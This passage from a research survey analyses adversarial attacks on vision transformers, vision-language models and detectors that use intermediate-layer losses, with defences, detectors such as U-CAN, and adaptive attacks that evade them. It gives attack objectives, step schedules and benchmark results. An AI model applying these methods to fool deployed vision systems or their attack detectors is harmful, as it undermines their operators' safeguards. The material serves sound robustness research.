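Islam and colleagues looked for neurons that ranked among the most important for the attacked image but not for the clean one, measuring importance as activation multiplied by gradient. They then scaled down those neurons' activations in chosen layers. Scaling them down in layer 0 alone brought accuracy back to a high level. Treating only the last layers left accuracy near zero, and accuracy began to recover substantially only when the treated layers extended from the last layer back to about layer 3.

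This is evidence that the attack depends on early neurons, since suppressing them prevents the wrong answer. Every attack on the pixels passes through the early layers, whichever layer its loss comes from, and a repair there protects all later layers. This does not mean that an attacker should put the loss in layer 0, because a loss near the output measures something closer to the final decision. The DETR result, in which the last encoder layer was the best one to attack, is therefore compatible with the finding that the first layer is the best one to repair.

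### Attacks on a vision-language model's image embedding

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder, usually a transformer, converts the image into features, or an embedding, which it passes to a language model. This embedding is an obvious intermediate point to attack. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked it in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* to compare direct answering with visual chain-of-thought, in which the model first picks out the most relevant region of the image and then uses a crop of that region along with the full image.

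One of their attacks is a version of Carlini–Wagner with the margin loss replaced by a distance between embeddings. With $f$ for the vision encoder, the algorithm as printed minimises

$$C\cdot\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

For an attack, the first term needs a minus sign, so that minimising the loss rewards a change in the embedding. As written, both terms are smallest when $\delta = 0$, so minimising their sum moves the altered image and its embedding back toward the originals.

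Correcting the sign isn't enough, because the algorithm starts from the clean image, where the gradient of a feature distance is zero. The printed versions of FGSM and of an iterative attack called BIM have the same problem, but the printed PGD avoids it by starting from random noise. Since all four attacks changed the models' accuracy in the experiments, the code presumably differs from the printed algorithms.

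The effects of the Carlini–Wagner version varied widely. On scanned receipts, the accuracy of VisCoT-7b, a model trained for visual chain-of-thought, fell from 34.8% to 2.0% when it used chain-of-thought. LLaVA-1.5-7b, a widely used open model, answered directly. Its accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 52% to 44%, while PGD on the same embedding distance lowered it to 19%. On bird photographs, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 58% to 66%. This rise may be chance, since all the bird scores are even numbers, which suggests a sample of only 50 questions. But moving an embedding away from its clean value does not necessarily move the answer away from the correct one.

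The five severity levels that Xu and colleagues defined for this attack may not be in order of strength. Higher levels give more weight to the embedding term and allow more steps, but they also lower the learning rate. The optimiser, Adam, moves each variable by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Each variable can therefore move about 0.2 in total at level 2 (200 steps of 0.001), but only about 0.05 at level 5 (500 steps of 0.0001). Xu and colleagues do not report how much the images changed.

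Xu and colleagues designed their experiment to compare two ways of answering, and it provides little evidence about inner-layer losses. The language model receives the image only through the vision encoder, so any successful attack on the image has to change the encoder's features. To test whether the embedding is a good place for the loss, they would have needed to include an attack on the language model's answer, with the same limit on pixel changes.

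### Adding feature losses to an output loss

*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of adding inner-layer losses to an output loss. To protect the person in a photograph, it alters the image slightly so that a video generator cannot turn it into a convincing fake video of them. The main model it attacks, CogVideoX-5B, is a diffusion transformer that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the photograph and a text prompt. The ordinary output attack raises the model's denoising loss, which is the error in the noise it predicts.

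Vu and colleagues add two kinds of feature loss. The collapse loss pulls the features of late layers towards those of the third layer. They chose the third layer because their plots of each layer's features showed almost no recognisable content there, and clear content only after layer 27. The anchor loss pulls the protected photograph's features towards those of an unrelated image, layer by layer. They apply it in both the denoising network and the separate encoder that first compresses the photograph.

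They then added the losses one at a time, with a pixel limit of 16/255 and 200 steps. Each row of the table covers 1,000 generated videos, five for each of 200 clips. Face similarity compares the face in the video with the one in the photograph. The quality score comes from a model trained to rate videos. Lower numbers mean better protection.

| Losses in the attack | Face similarity | Video quality |
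|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss only | 0.582 | 0.610 |
| With collapse loss | 0.535 | 0.607 |
| With anchor loss in the photo encoder | 0.507 | 0.580 |
| With anchor loss in the denoising network | 0.493 | 0.575 |
| With both anchor losses | 0.484 | 0.567 |
| With both anchor losses and collapse loss | 0.476 | 0.567 |

A final step added two losses from outside networks that compare images, and lowered face similarity to 0.462. On the full benchmark of 1,000 clips, videos from unaltered photographs scored 0.721 for face similarity and 0.802 for quality.

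This design includes a run with the output loss alone and the other settings unchanged, a comparison missing from Nazeri and colleagues' experiments. Each inner-layer loss improved protection, and together they lowered face similarity by a further 0.106. The printed objective adds the terms without separate weights, so the gain does not seem to come from tuning their weights. However, the results come from a single set of runs on one model, and the last improvements in the table are small enough that they could be due to chance.

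Feature losses improved this attack, but the reason may have nothing to do with inner layers giving a better gradient. A generator can predict the noise badly and still produce a recognisable person, so a higher denoising loss is only loosely related to the score that Vu and colleagues care about. The anchor loss draws the features towards a different picture, which more directly affects whether the person remains recognisable. An output loss that compared the generated face with the original might have achieved the same gain, though it would take a lot of computation to run through all the denoising steps.

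Vu and colleagues also applied the collapse loss to different sets of layers, keeping the rest of their method the same. Face similarity was between 0.458 and 0.470 whether they used only the last layer, the last two, three or four, or every layer after the 27th. The number of layers made almost no difference, just as attacking all six of DETR's encoder layers was no better than attacking only the last. But all their settings included the final layer, so these results don't show whether an early or middle layer would have worked as well.

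## Tests on defended models

The victim models discussed so far had no defences, and output attacks were already effective against them. An intermediate-layer loss could be more useful against a model trained to resist attacks, because PGD leaves much of such a model's accuracy intact and may be missing internal weaknesses. The direct tests of this idea used convolutional image classifiers, and the evidence for transformers is indirect.

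### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a model resistant is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack such as PGD alters the training images to raise the model's loss, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training is slow, because each update of the weights needs a new attack, and it reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues report that a CIFAR10 classifier scored 95.0% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, similar networks attacked by PGD with a budget of 8/255 scored 0% after ordinary training and 45.3% after adversarial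 training. The loss $L$ is computed from the model's output, so adversarial training doesn't directly require the hidden layers to be stable.

### Fragile layers inside robust classifiers

Kumari and colleagues tested the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks by running PGD on the features at one layer, treating the layers above it as a complete model. They limited the size of the perturbation at each layer according to how far ordinary adversarial images move that layer's features. The upper layers were generally less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the pixels.

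Attacking hidden features directly overstates the danger from an attacker who can only change pixels. Suppose every allowed pixel change moves two hidden features by the same amount, between −1 and 1. An attack on the features can move each one separately within that range, for example by (1, −1). If the later layers give a wrong label when the first feature rises by more than 1.5 relative to the second, this attack succeeds. No pixel attack can cause that error, because pixel changes leave the difference between the two features unchanged.

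Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the weakness by changing pixels. Their attack alternates between finding a feature change that makes the upper layers misclassify the image and finding a pixel change that produces those features. Even at the best layer, it was only about as strong as ten-step PGD on CIFAR10 (47.5% accuracy remaining, against 47.4% for PGD) and CIFAR100 (22.9% against 23.0%). It was clearly stronger only on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 90.8% under their attack and 92.5% under PGD.

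The discovery was more useful for defence. Two extra epochs of training on both altered images and altered hidden features raised CIFAR10 accuracy under 100-step PGD to 53.0%. The same amount of extra adversarial training on images alone gave 46.2%, and adding random noise to the features gave 46.4%. When Croce and Hein re-tested the improved model with stronger attacks, it scored 49.1%, compared with 44.0% for a standard adversarially trained model, so most of the gain seems to be real.

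### LAFEAT

*LAFEAT* is the main attempt to use fragile hidden layers to build a stronger attack. Yu and colleagues attack a weighted mixture of rescaled logits from the model itself and from a linear head on a hidden layer. The best layer was most often the second-to-last residual block.

The attack starts from the clean image or a random point nearby and takes $I$ steps by the sign of the gradient. Step $i$ has size

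$$\alpha_i = 2\epsilon\Big(1-\frac{i}{I}\Big), \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1.$$

With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the first step can move a pixel across the whole allowed range, and the last is only 0.16/255. A momentum term also carries over part of the previous step's movement. If the attack fails, it tries another weight for the mixture, then targets each of the other nine classes. With six weights and ten objectives (one untargeted, nine targeted), the attack takes at most 6,000 steps per image.

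Before building the full attack, Yu and colleagues ran a simpler test on seven published defences. They used 100 steps of PGD to fool the head on one hidden layer, ignoring the real output, and repeated this for different layers. These images often fooled the complete model too, even when it had withstood PGD on the output. Yu and colleagues concluded that evaluators should not treat a defended model as a single function from image to output.

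The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 for those seven defences. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, none of which uses an intermediate-layer loss.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.8 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 69.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 73.1 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
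| Sensible adversarial training | 91.5 | 59.9 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 93.3 | 78.7 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.8 | 77.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.2 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all seven defended models, but by at most 2.3 percentage points. Average accuracy was 65.4% under PGD, 23.2% under AutoAttack and 22.3% under LAFEAT. Attacks whose losses used only the model's output could therefore do almost all of the damage. A longer version of LAFEAT, with up to 100,000 steps per image, lowered accuracy on any model by at most another 0.1 points.

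### Defences that hide their gradients

The defences may have made the gradient of the output loss useless to PGD without making the model much more robust, which would explain these results more simply than fragile hidden layers. An attack through a newly trained head on a hidden layer bypasses whatever spoils the gradient in the last layers, so it would work even if the hidden features were no more vulnerable than the output.

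The clearest case is the model trained with neural level sets, the classifier mentioned earlier whose output gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until Croce and Hein rescaled its logits. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 79.8%, while AutoAttack's random search, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 48.0% on its own. A random search should not beat a gradient attack by 32 points unless the gradients are unreliable.

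Croce and Hein's 2020 paper, published before LAFEAT appeared, tested five of the seven defences. The next table gives the models' accuracy under three versions of Auto-PGD, an attack that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The first version ran once with cross-entropy loss. The second used Croce and Hein's own loss, the margin divided by a gap between logits, with five restarts. The third used a targeted form of that loss against nine classes in turn.

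| Defence | Cross-entropy | Scaled margin | Scaled margin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.7 | 44.5 | 41.2 |
| Feature scattering | 64.4 | 49.0 | 37.3 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.4 | 49.4 | 37.5 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.6 | 48.4 | 35.9 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 8.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Changing the loss was nearly enough by itself against neural level sets, but attacks on feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible training also needed the targeted runs. Restarts probably contributed little, since PGD with cross-entropy left adversarial interpolation with 73.1% accuracy both in the single run by Yu and colleagues and with five restarts in *Imbalanced Gradients*.

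But some output attacks that go beyond plain PGD still fail badly. *Imbalanced Gradients* also tests an attack that uses the ordinary margin loss against every possible target class, with five restarts and a small fixed step. It left a model trained with adversarial interpolation at 66.3% accuracy, while Croce and Hein's targeted attack, which uses a scaled loss and shrinking steps, left it at 37.5%. An evaluator who had tried only the ordinary margin loss would have thought the model very robust, and would then have seen an attack through a hidden layer as a breakthrough.

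The same paper suggests why PGD overestimated the robustness of several of these defences. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use label smoothing, which trains the model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This flattens the rival logits, which shrinks their gradients and creates the imbalance within the margin loss described earlier. When the researchers added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under their own attack on the separate logits barely changed, going from 44.7% to 44.5%.

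An ensemble built around that attack reduced accuracy to 36.3% on feature scattering, 36.6% on adversarial interpolation and 33.8% on sensible training. Accuracy under LAFEAT is still 0.2 to 1.3 points lower. Attacks that use the hidden layer may therefore find a few adversarial examples that good attacks on the output miss, but all of these models are far less robust than PGD had suggested.

### How much the hidden layer adds

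Unlike PGD, LAFEAT uses a hidden layer, rescales the loss, shrinks its steps and includes targeted runs. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four changes on 14 defences, including the seven above, and counted how many defences each combination beat AutoAttack on. The hidden layer alone beat AutoAttack on four defences, targeted runs alone on two, shrinking steps alone on one and the rescaled loss alone on none. The other three changes together beat it on nine defences without the hidden layer and on all 14 with it.

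Using the hidden layer was therefore the most useful single change, and it still helped when combined with the others. But a count of wins doesn't measure their size. The version with the hidden layer also searches over several mixture weights, so it gets several tries at each image. A fair test would give the output-only version as many restarts.

A separate experiment measured the size of the effect on a standard adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the hidden layer, and 41.05% under LAFEAT with it. The better output attack therefore lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, and using the hidden layer lowered it by another 0.16.

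Results on the other 13 CIFAR10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. Most of these defences were variants of adversarial training whose robust accuracy PGD had overestimated by only a few percentage points. LAFEAT's average lead over AutoAttack was 0.13 points, or about 13 images in a test set of 10,000. Yu and colleagues took the AutoAttack scores from its public results page instead of rerunning the attack, so differences this small could partly reflect other differences in how the tests were run.

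For convolutional classifiers, an intermediate-layer loss is most useful as a check on the evaluation. If attacking a hidden layer is far more effective than attacking the output, the output gradients are probably misleading, and a different output loss is worth trying before attributing the vulnerability to the hidden layers.

### Adversarially trained detection transformers

Weak evaluations have also been a problem for object detectors. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) re-tested several defended convolutional detectors in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. One defence, AARD, had a reported average precision of 41.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under a PGD attack on the class loss, with a step as large as the whole budget. An attack that still targeted only the output, with the same budget but a step a quarter as long, reduced the score to 0.7. AARD relied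 on a component to identify adversarial images, and that component detected large changes but not a series of small ones.

Li and colleagues then trained more robust detectors, including DN-DETR, a version of DETR that learns faster. Their main change was to start from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs much larger than the detection datasets. Earlier work had started from a backbone trained on clean images and applied adversarial training only to the detection task. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, with a learning rate ten times lower for the backbone than for the rest, to preserve what the backbone had learned.

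The table shows the results for DN-DETR on COCO, with a budget of 4/255 and 20 steps of PGD. All scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Version of DN-DETR | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 |
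| Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| As above, with a deeper backbone and half the encoder | 53.0 | 32.8 | 47.8 |

Starting from a robust backbone raised the score under the class attack by 9.3 points and recovered some clean accuracy. A better backbone design, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, added another 4.3 points. When Li and colleagues cut the transformer encoder from six layers to three and deepened the backbone, both clean and attacked scores rose slightly. The type of detector mattered much less than the backbone. Two convolutional detectors with the same robust ResNet-50 scored 25.5 and 25.2 under the class attack, close to DN-DETR's 27.7.

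The last column is also relevant to the decoder-layer attack by Nazeri and colleagues, which uses only box losses for the inner-layer terms in its main optimisation. Attacking the final box loss lowered the adversarially trained models' scores by only 1.2 to 5.3 points. Box losses from earlier decoder layers might be more effective, but they would have to be far more effective to compete with a plain attack on the class loss. The comparison is slightly unfair to box attacks, since boxes that shift a little can still count as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

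All of these attacks used the detector's final loss. Jayasundara and colleagues, whose attention loss was so effective on ordinary DETR, tested no adversarially trained models and left defences for encoder attention to future work. Their experiments and those of Li and colleagues therefore don't show whether attacking a robust detection transformer with an attention loss would reveal weaknesses that an output loss misses. LAFEAT's ablations make the equivalent comparison only for convolutional networks.

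Either result is plausible. A robust backbone should pass on smaller changes to the encoder's tokens, which would weaken an attack that uses an attention loss. But adversarial training protects a model mainly against images found by the attack used in training. Measurements by Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that output attacks work mainly through the value vectors, so training against these attacks could leave attention relatively unprotected. Li and colleagues have released their trained detectors, so this would be fairly easy to test.

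### Which layer to defend

If attacks can target different layers, a defender has to decide where to apply adversarial training. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small text transformer that compresses a sentence, sends it over a noisy radio channel and reconstructs it. They assume the attacker has access to the transmitter and can directly alter the hidden representation after the embedding (the vectors that represent the input words), after the encoder's three layers, or after a further step that compresses each vector from 128 numbers to 16.

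Without a defence, the encoder's output was by far the most vulnerable point. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the output contains the right words, an attack there reduced the score to about 0.10. The same limit on each number gave a score of 0.71 at the embedding and 0.96 after compression. Slim and colleagues could predict this order from the clean gradient at each point $j$, using

$$s_j = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_{Z_j} L\|_1,$$

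where $Z_j$ is the representation at that point. This is the largest increase in loss that a change within the limit could cause if the network were linear. It is the calculation Goodfellow and colleagues made for pixels, applied to a hidden layer. The prediction is encouraging but not yet strong evidence, because a random guess would put three points in the right order one time in six.

Training against attacks on the encoder's output raised the score under those attacks to 0.64 but lowered the score under attacks on the embedding from 0.71 to about 0.27. Training against embedding attacks raised both scores, to 0.85 under embedding attacks and about 0.71 under encoder attacks, so it protected the encoder's output better than training against encoder attacks did. It also reduced accuracy on clean text less (by 0.09 instead of 0.26). A model trained against both attacks kept most of the improvement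 under encoder attacks and avoided much of the drop under embedding attacks.

The likely reason is that a change to the embedding passes through the whole encoder, so training on it also makes the model more robust to altered encoder outputs. Training at a later point doesn't expose the earlier layers to altered inputs. This explanation fits the importance of a robust backbone in detectors, and the finding by Islam and colleagues that repairing a vision transformer's first layer restored accuracy when repairing its last layers did not.

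The result carries over to images only in part, because an attacker who can only change pixels cannot set hidden features freely, as in the example of the two linked features above. The attacks also used steps more than three times as long as the perturbation limit, which push each pixel value to one end of its allowed range at every step. An overlong step made AARD look robust, so these defences also need testing with smaller steps.

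The four defences also failed on a second task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. When Slim and colleagues replaced the decoder with a classifier, three of the defences produced models that gave the same answer for every sentence. The fourth, training after compression, produced a model that worked on clean text, but under embedding attacks it did worse than the undefended classifier, by 5 to 11 points on one dataset and about 31 on the other.

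### Defences that read hidden features

Another kind of defence detects manipulated inputs without changing the model. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) introduces one such detector, U-CAN, which attaches small auxiliary networks to a frozen classifier's hidden layers. Each auxiliary network reduces a layer's features to a low-dimensional unit vector. Training on clean images pulls the vectors for each class towards a common centre and pushes different classes apart. An adversarial image often starts near one class in the early layers and drifts towards another in the later ones, and the tighter clusters make this shift easier to detect.

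An existing method then combines the vectors from several layers to decide whether to flag the image. The best version used Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which trains a classifier on each layer's features and rejects inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using three image datasets. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of adversarial images caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test images are adversarial, flagging every image gives an F1 of 66.7, so a useful detector must score higher. On the transformer, DNR without the auxiliary networks was practically useless, scoring between 66.4 and 69.0 against PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. With the auxiliary networks, it scored between 92.6 and 99.4, averaging 96.1.

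A far simpler method achieved much of that performance without reading hidden features. It flags an image whenever the classifier's highest output probability falls below a threshold. On ViT-B/16, it averaged 94.3 and beat U-CAN on the ImageNet images, 99.0 to 96.9. U-CAN's advantage on the transformer came entirely from the mammal dataset. On the convolutional networks, the simple method often failed completely, and the hidden features were much more useful.

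All these scores are optimistic because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each combination of attack, model and dataset. A real defender must set the threshold before knowing which attack will be used.

The attackers in those tests also ignored the defence, so Mizrahi and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. It uses an intermediate-layer loss to move the image's hidden features towards those of clean images from the nearest wrong class, so that the features look normal for the wrong label. An output loss can change the label, but it does not penalise abnormal hidden features.

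U-CAN's average score over all models fell from 90.1 to 70.0. On ViT-B/16 the score was 80.6 for CIFAR10, 72.2 for the ImageNet images and 66.6 for the mammals, where the defence had become no better than flagging everything. These figures may overstate U-CAN's robustness, because Mizrahi and colleagues took the attack from earlier work on a different defence based on nearest neighbours. An attack designed around U-CAN's auxiliary networks might lower the scores further.

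Adaptive attacks can easily be too weak. Mizrahi and colleagues wrote another one for a rival defence that shuffles image patches and checks whether the label changes. On ViT-B/16 with the ImageNet images, that defence scored 98.6 under the adaptive attack, the same as under the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The added term seems to have had no effect in this test, so the high score is poor evidence that the defence is robust.

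Defences that read hidden features can also fail without an adaptive attacker. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a defence for vision-language models that breaks hidden activations into many features and flags images that activate too many of the features associated with attacks. The defence is less accurate when the images or the attack differ from those used to set the threshold. In the first vision layer, three attacks activated many of the same features, but in deeper layers one attack shared progressively fewer features with the other two. A defence that reads early layers might therefore detect unfamiliar attacks more reliably, though an attacker who knew this could add a loss on those layers too.

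## Tests of transfer to unseen models

The theoretical limit on what an intermediate-layer loss can add doesn't apply to transfer attacks, because their goal is to disrupt the victim model rather than the surrogate. An image that disrupts the victim more is better, even if it disrupts the surrogate less. Most of the work on this idea uses image classifiers.

### Overfitting the surrogate

Output attacks can transfer worse as they get stronger against the source model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial images on a ResNet-50 classifier and tested them on 12 other models. A single FGSM step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and the other models on an average of 28.7%. Ten smaller steps on the same loss fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but the other models on an average of only 21.7%. The extra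 steps had overfitted the images to quirks of ResNet-50 that the other models did not share.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, studied transfer in ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. They attacked one network of each pair (the surrogate) and compared its input gradient with that of the other (the victim). After the first few steps, the two gradients grew less and less alike. The researchers then replaced parts of the surrogate's gradient with the victim's. Transfer improved markedly when they replaced either the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores or the record of which units in the upper layers were active, both of which belong to the top of the network.

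The case for inner-layer losses also depends on the assumption that models trained on similar photographs learn similar early features, even if they combine them differently later. A loss on those early features would skip the layers where the surrogate and the victim differ most. Li and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work and do not test it.

### Enlarging an existing perturbation

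*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman et al., 2019) proposed the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which first runs an output attack for ten steps to get an adversarial image $x'$. It then computes how $x'$ changed the features at one layer $l$, $v=\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)$. Finally, it starts again from the clean image $x$ and maximises the inner product described earlier, $\langle \phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l(x),\, v\rangle$, which pushes the features as far as possible in the direction of $v$.

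The guide transfers better than random noise, though it does not point in the best direction for transfer. Huang and colleagues reasoned that straying somewhat from the guide is worthwhile if this makes the perturbation larger. The budget caps the size of the change in pixels, so this trade isn't possible there, but it doesn't directly cap the change in hidden features. ILA can therefore enlarge the change in features without altering any pixel by more than before.

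The CIFAR10 tests used ResNet18 as the surrogate and gave ILA and the ordinary attack 20 steps each. The ordinary attack used momentum, which mixes each gradient with those of earlier steps. Three unseen classifiers were less accurate under ILA than under the ordinary attack, with accuracy falling from 33.8% to 30.6%, from 35.1% to 30.4%, and from 45.1% to 37.7%. When the guide came from a Carlini–Wagner attack, the gains were far larger, with accuracy falling from about 85% to 42% on two of the classifiers. Much of that gain may come from using more of the pixel budget, because the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find a small change and gains little from continuing once the surrogate is wrong, whereas ILA makes the feature change as large as the budget allows.

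Huang and colleagues also applied ILA to the output of TAP, an earlier feature attack that increases the distance from the clean features at every layer. On ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 36.3%. ILA at a single layer, with TAP's image as the guide, reduced it to 15.2%. This fits the earlier point that a loss based on distance alone rewards feature changes that don't affect the output. However, the researchers used their own implementation of TAP because its code was not public.

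A second version of the loss gives separate weights to the size of the feature change and to how well its direction matches the guide's. It lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and the best weight was different for each victim model. An attack using this loss as printed also can't start from the clean image, because a feature change of zero has no direction to compare with the guide's.

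### Which layer to enlarge

An attacker without access to the victim model can't test every layer on it, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a layer using only the surrogate. They ran ILA once for each candidate layer and, at every layer, measured how much more the result changed the features than the guide did. When ILA targeted a middle layer, this increase typically peaked at that layer. They chose the latest layer that still showed a peak, which was layer 4 for ResNet18, whose layers were numbered 0 to 6. For three of the four surrogates, the chosen layer was the one that transferred best. For GoogLeNet, it fell short of the best layer by up to 1.3 points with the momentum attack and up to 7.3 with Carlini–Wagner.

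The researchers explain the advantage of fairly late layers with two trends. First, the deeper the layer, the more closely the guide's direction matched that of a perturbation built to fool all four of their test models. Second, later layers have a simpler, more nearly linear relation to the output, so pushing in a fixed direction works better. But in the last layers, this relation becomes too specific to the surrogate. When the researchers added three linear layers near the top of ResNet18, transfer from those layers deteriorated quickly, though less so when they put nonlinearities between those layers.

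With ResNet18 as the surrogate, the best layer for transfer, layer 4, was a poor choice for attacking the surrogate itself. ILA at that layer left ResNet18 with 11.3% accuracy, while the ordinary momentum attack left it with 5.7%. ILA at layer 6 left 2.3%, but if that layer outputs the class scores, the ILA objective there is another output loss, one that cannot saturate, and the result is not evidence that intermediate-layer losses make a stronger white-box attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the simpler loss was easier to optimise. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, ILA beat the momentum attack on the surrogate even at the layer that transferred best, leaving 4.0% accuracy instead of 6.4%.

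### Perturbation decay

ILA can make the feature change larger by letting it deviate from the guide's direction. Suppose the guide changes two features by (2, 0). A change of (3, 0) has an inner product of 6 with the guide, and a change of (3.5, 2) has an inner product of 7. ILA scores the latter higher, although its change to the second feature may work against the attack. In an experiment with VGG-19, Li and colleagues found that ILA's feature changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the guide. Smaller changes exactly in the guide's direction did more damage to the victim model.

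Their remedy is to search for the direction and the size in one stage. Split the surrogate at some layer into a lower part $\phi$ and an upper part $g$. The attack shrinks the feature change by a factor $\gamma$ before passing it to the upper part, and maximises the ordinary loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\Big(g\big(\phi(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,[\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)]\big),\; y\Big).$$

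With $\gamma=1$, this is an ordinary output attack. With $\gamma=10$, the attack optimizes the image to fool the upper layers when they receive only a tenth of the feature change. The finished image produces the full change, which is ten times as large and in the same direction. The effect on the output doesn't grow tenfold, because the upper layers are not linear.

The method also keeps the surrogate's and victim's gradients with respect to the image more similar, because the shrunken features keep the surrogate's prediction closer to the victim's. In an ordinary attack, the surrogate soon becomes confidently wrong, while the victim is usually less wrong.

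On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested attacks on 13 victim models, using a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The plain iterative attack fooled the victims on 22.4% of images on average. An improved version of ILA reached 47.0%, and perturbation decay reached 57.1%. On the four vision transformers among the victims, perturbation decay averaged 23.5%, compared with 4.3% for the plain attack. An output attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step reached 46.9% across all 13 victims. Combining random resizing with perturbation decay gave the highest average, 63.2%.

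It is debatable whether perturbation decay is an intermediate-layer loss, because it intervenes at an inner layer but uses cross-entropy loss at the output. For the main test, Li and colleagues split ResNet-50 at the end of its second group of blocks, but splitting it at any of the first eleven positions gave more than 53%. Even the first layer gave 53.1%, about 31 of the 35 percentage points gained over the plain attack. That layer is so close to the pixels that shrinking the feature change is similar to shrinking the pixel change, and the surrogate and victim have hardly any learned features to share there. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking the gradient at a less adversarial point, with only a few percentage points coming from the choice of a good inner layer. Some of the benefit may also come from random noise that the researchers added to the clean image at each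 step to match their competitors.

### A prediction from every block

For vision transformers, Naseer and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2021, which they called a self-ensemble. It treats one transformer as a set of classifiers of increasing depth. After every block, the attacker takes the class token, passes it through a small refinement module and then through the model's classifier, and adds up the losses:

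$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(C(R_k(\phi_k(x+\delta))),\; y\big).$$

Here $\phi_k$ gives the class token after block $k$, $R_k$ is that block's refinement module, and $C$ is the classifier that all blocks share. The modules need training because the model learned to classify only from its last block, so earlier class tokens do not suit the classifier. The objective has the same form as the sum of DETR's auxiliary decoder losses. As in *LAFEAT*, the attacker has to add the missing prediction heads.

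Every block contributes to the loss, so no layer has to be chosen. An image that fools the model at all depths may depend less on the quirks of the model's last layers. The method resembles attacking several surrogates at once, a standard way to improve transfer, but needs only one surrogate.

### A hundred attacks under one protocol

Each of these methods did well in its designers' tests, but those tests used different budgets, surrogates and victims. Wang and colleagues re-ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They tested the attacks on four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. In most cases ResNet-50 was the surrogate, and feature losses used the momentum attack as their optimiser.

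The table compares several feature losses with attacks that keep the output loss. FIA weights each hidden feature by its importance for the true class, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image, and then suppresses the important ones. NAA estimates importance from how the output changes along a path between images. YAILA, a successor to ILA, computes its guide from all the steps of the first attack. BFA is designed to separate features that matter only to the surrogate from those that other models share. P2FA changes the important features several times and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features. The last two rows, MEF and OPS, keep the output loss. MEF searches for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, and OPS averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies.

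| Attack built on ResNet-50 | All 13 models | Without ResNet-50 | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 27.7 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Momentum attack | 38.3 | 33.1 | 22.8 |
| YAILA | 33.8 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| ILA | 39.4 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| NAA | 40.6 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| FIA | 41.0 | 36.2 | 24.7 |
| Perturbation decay | 62.5 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
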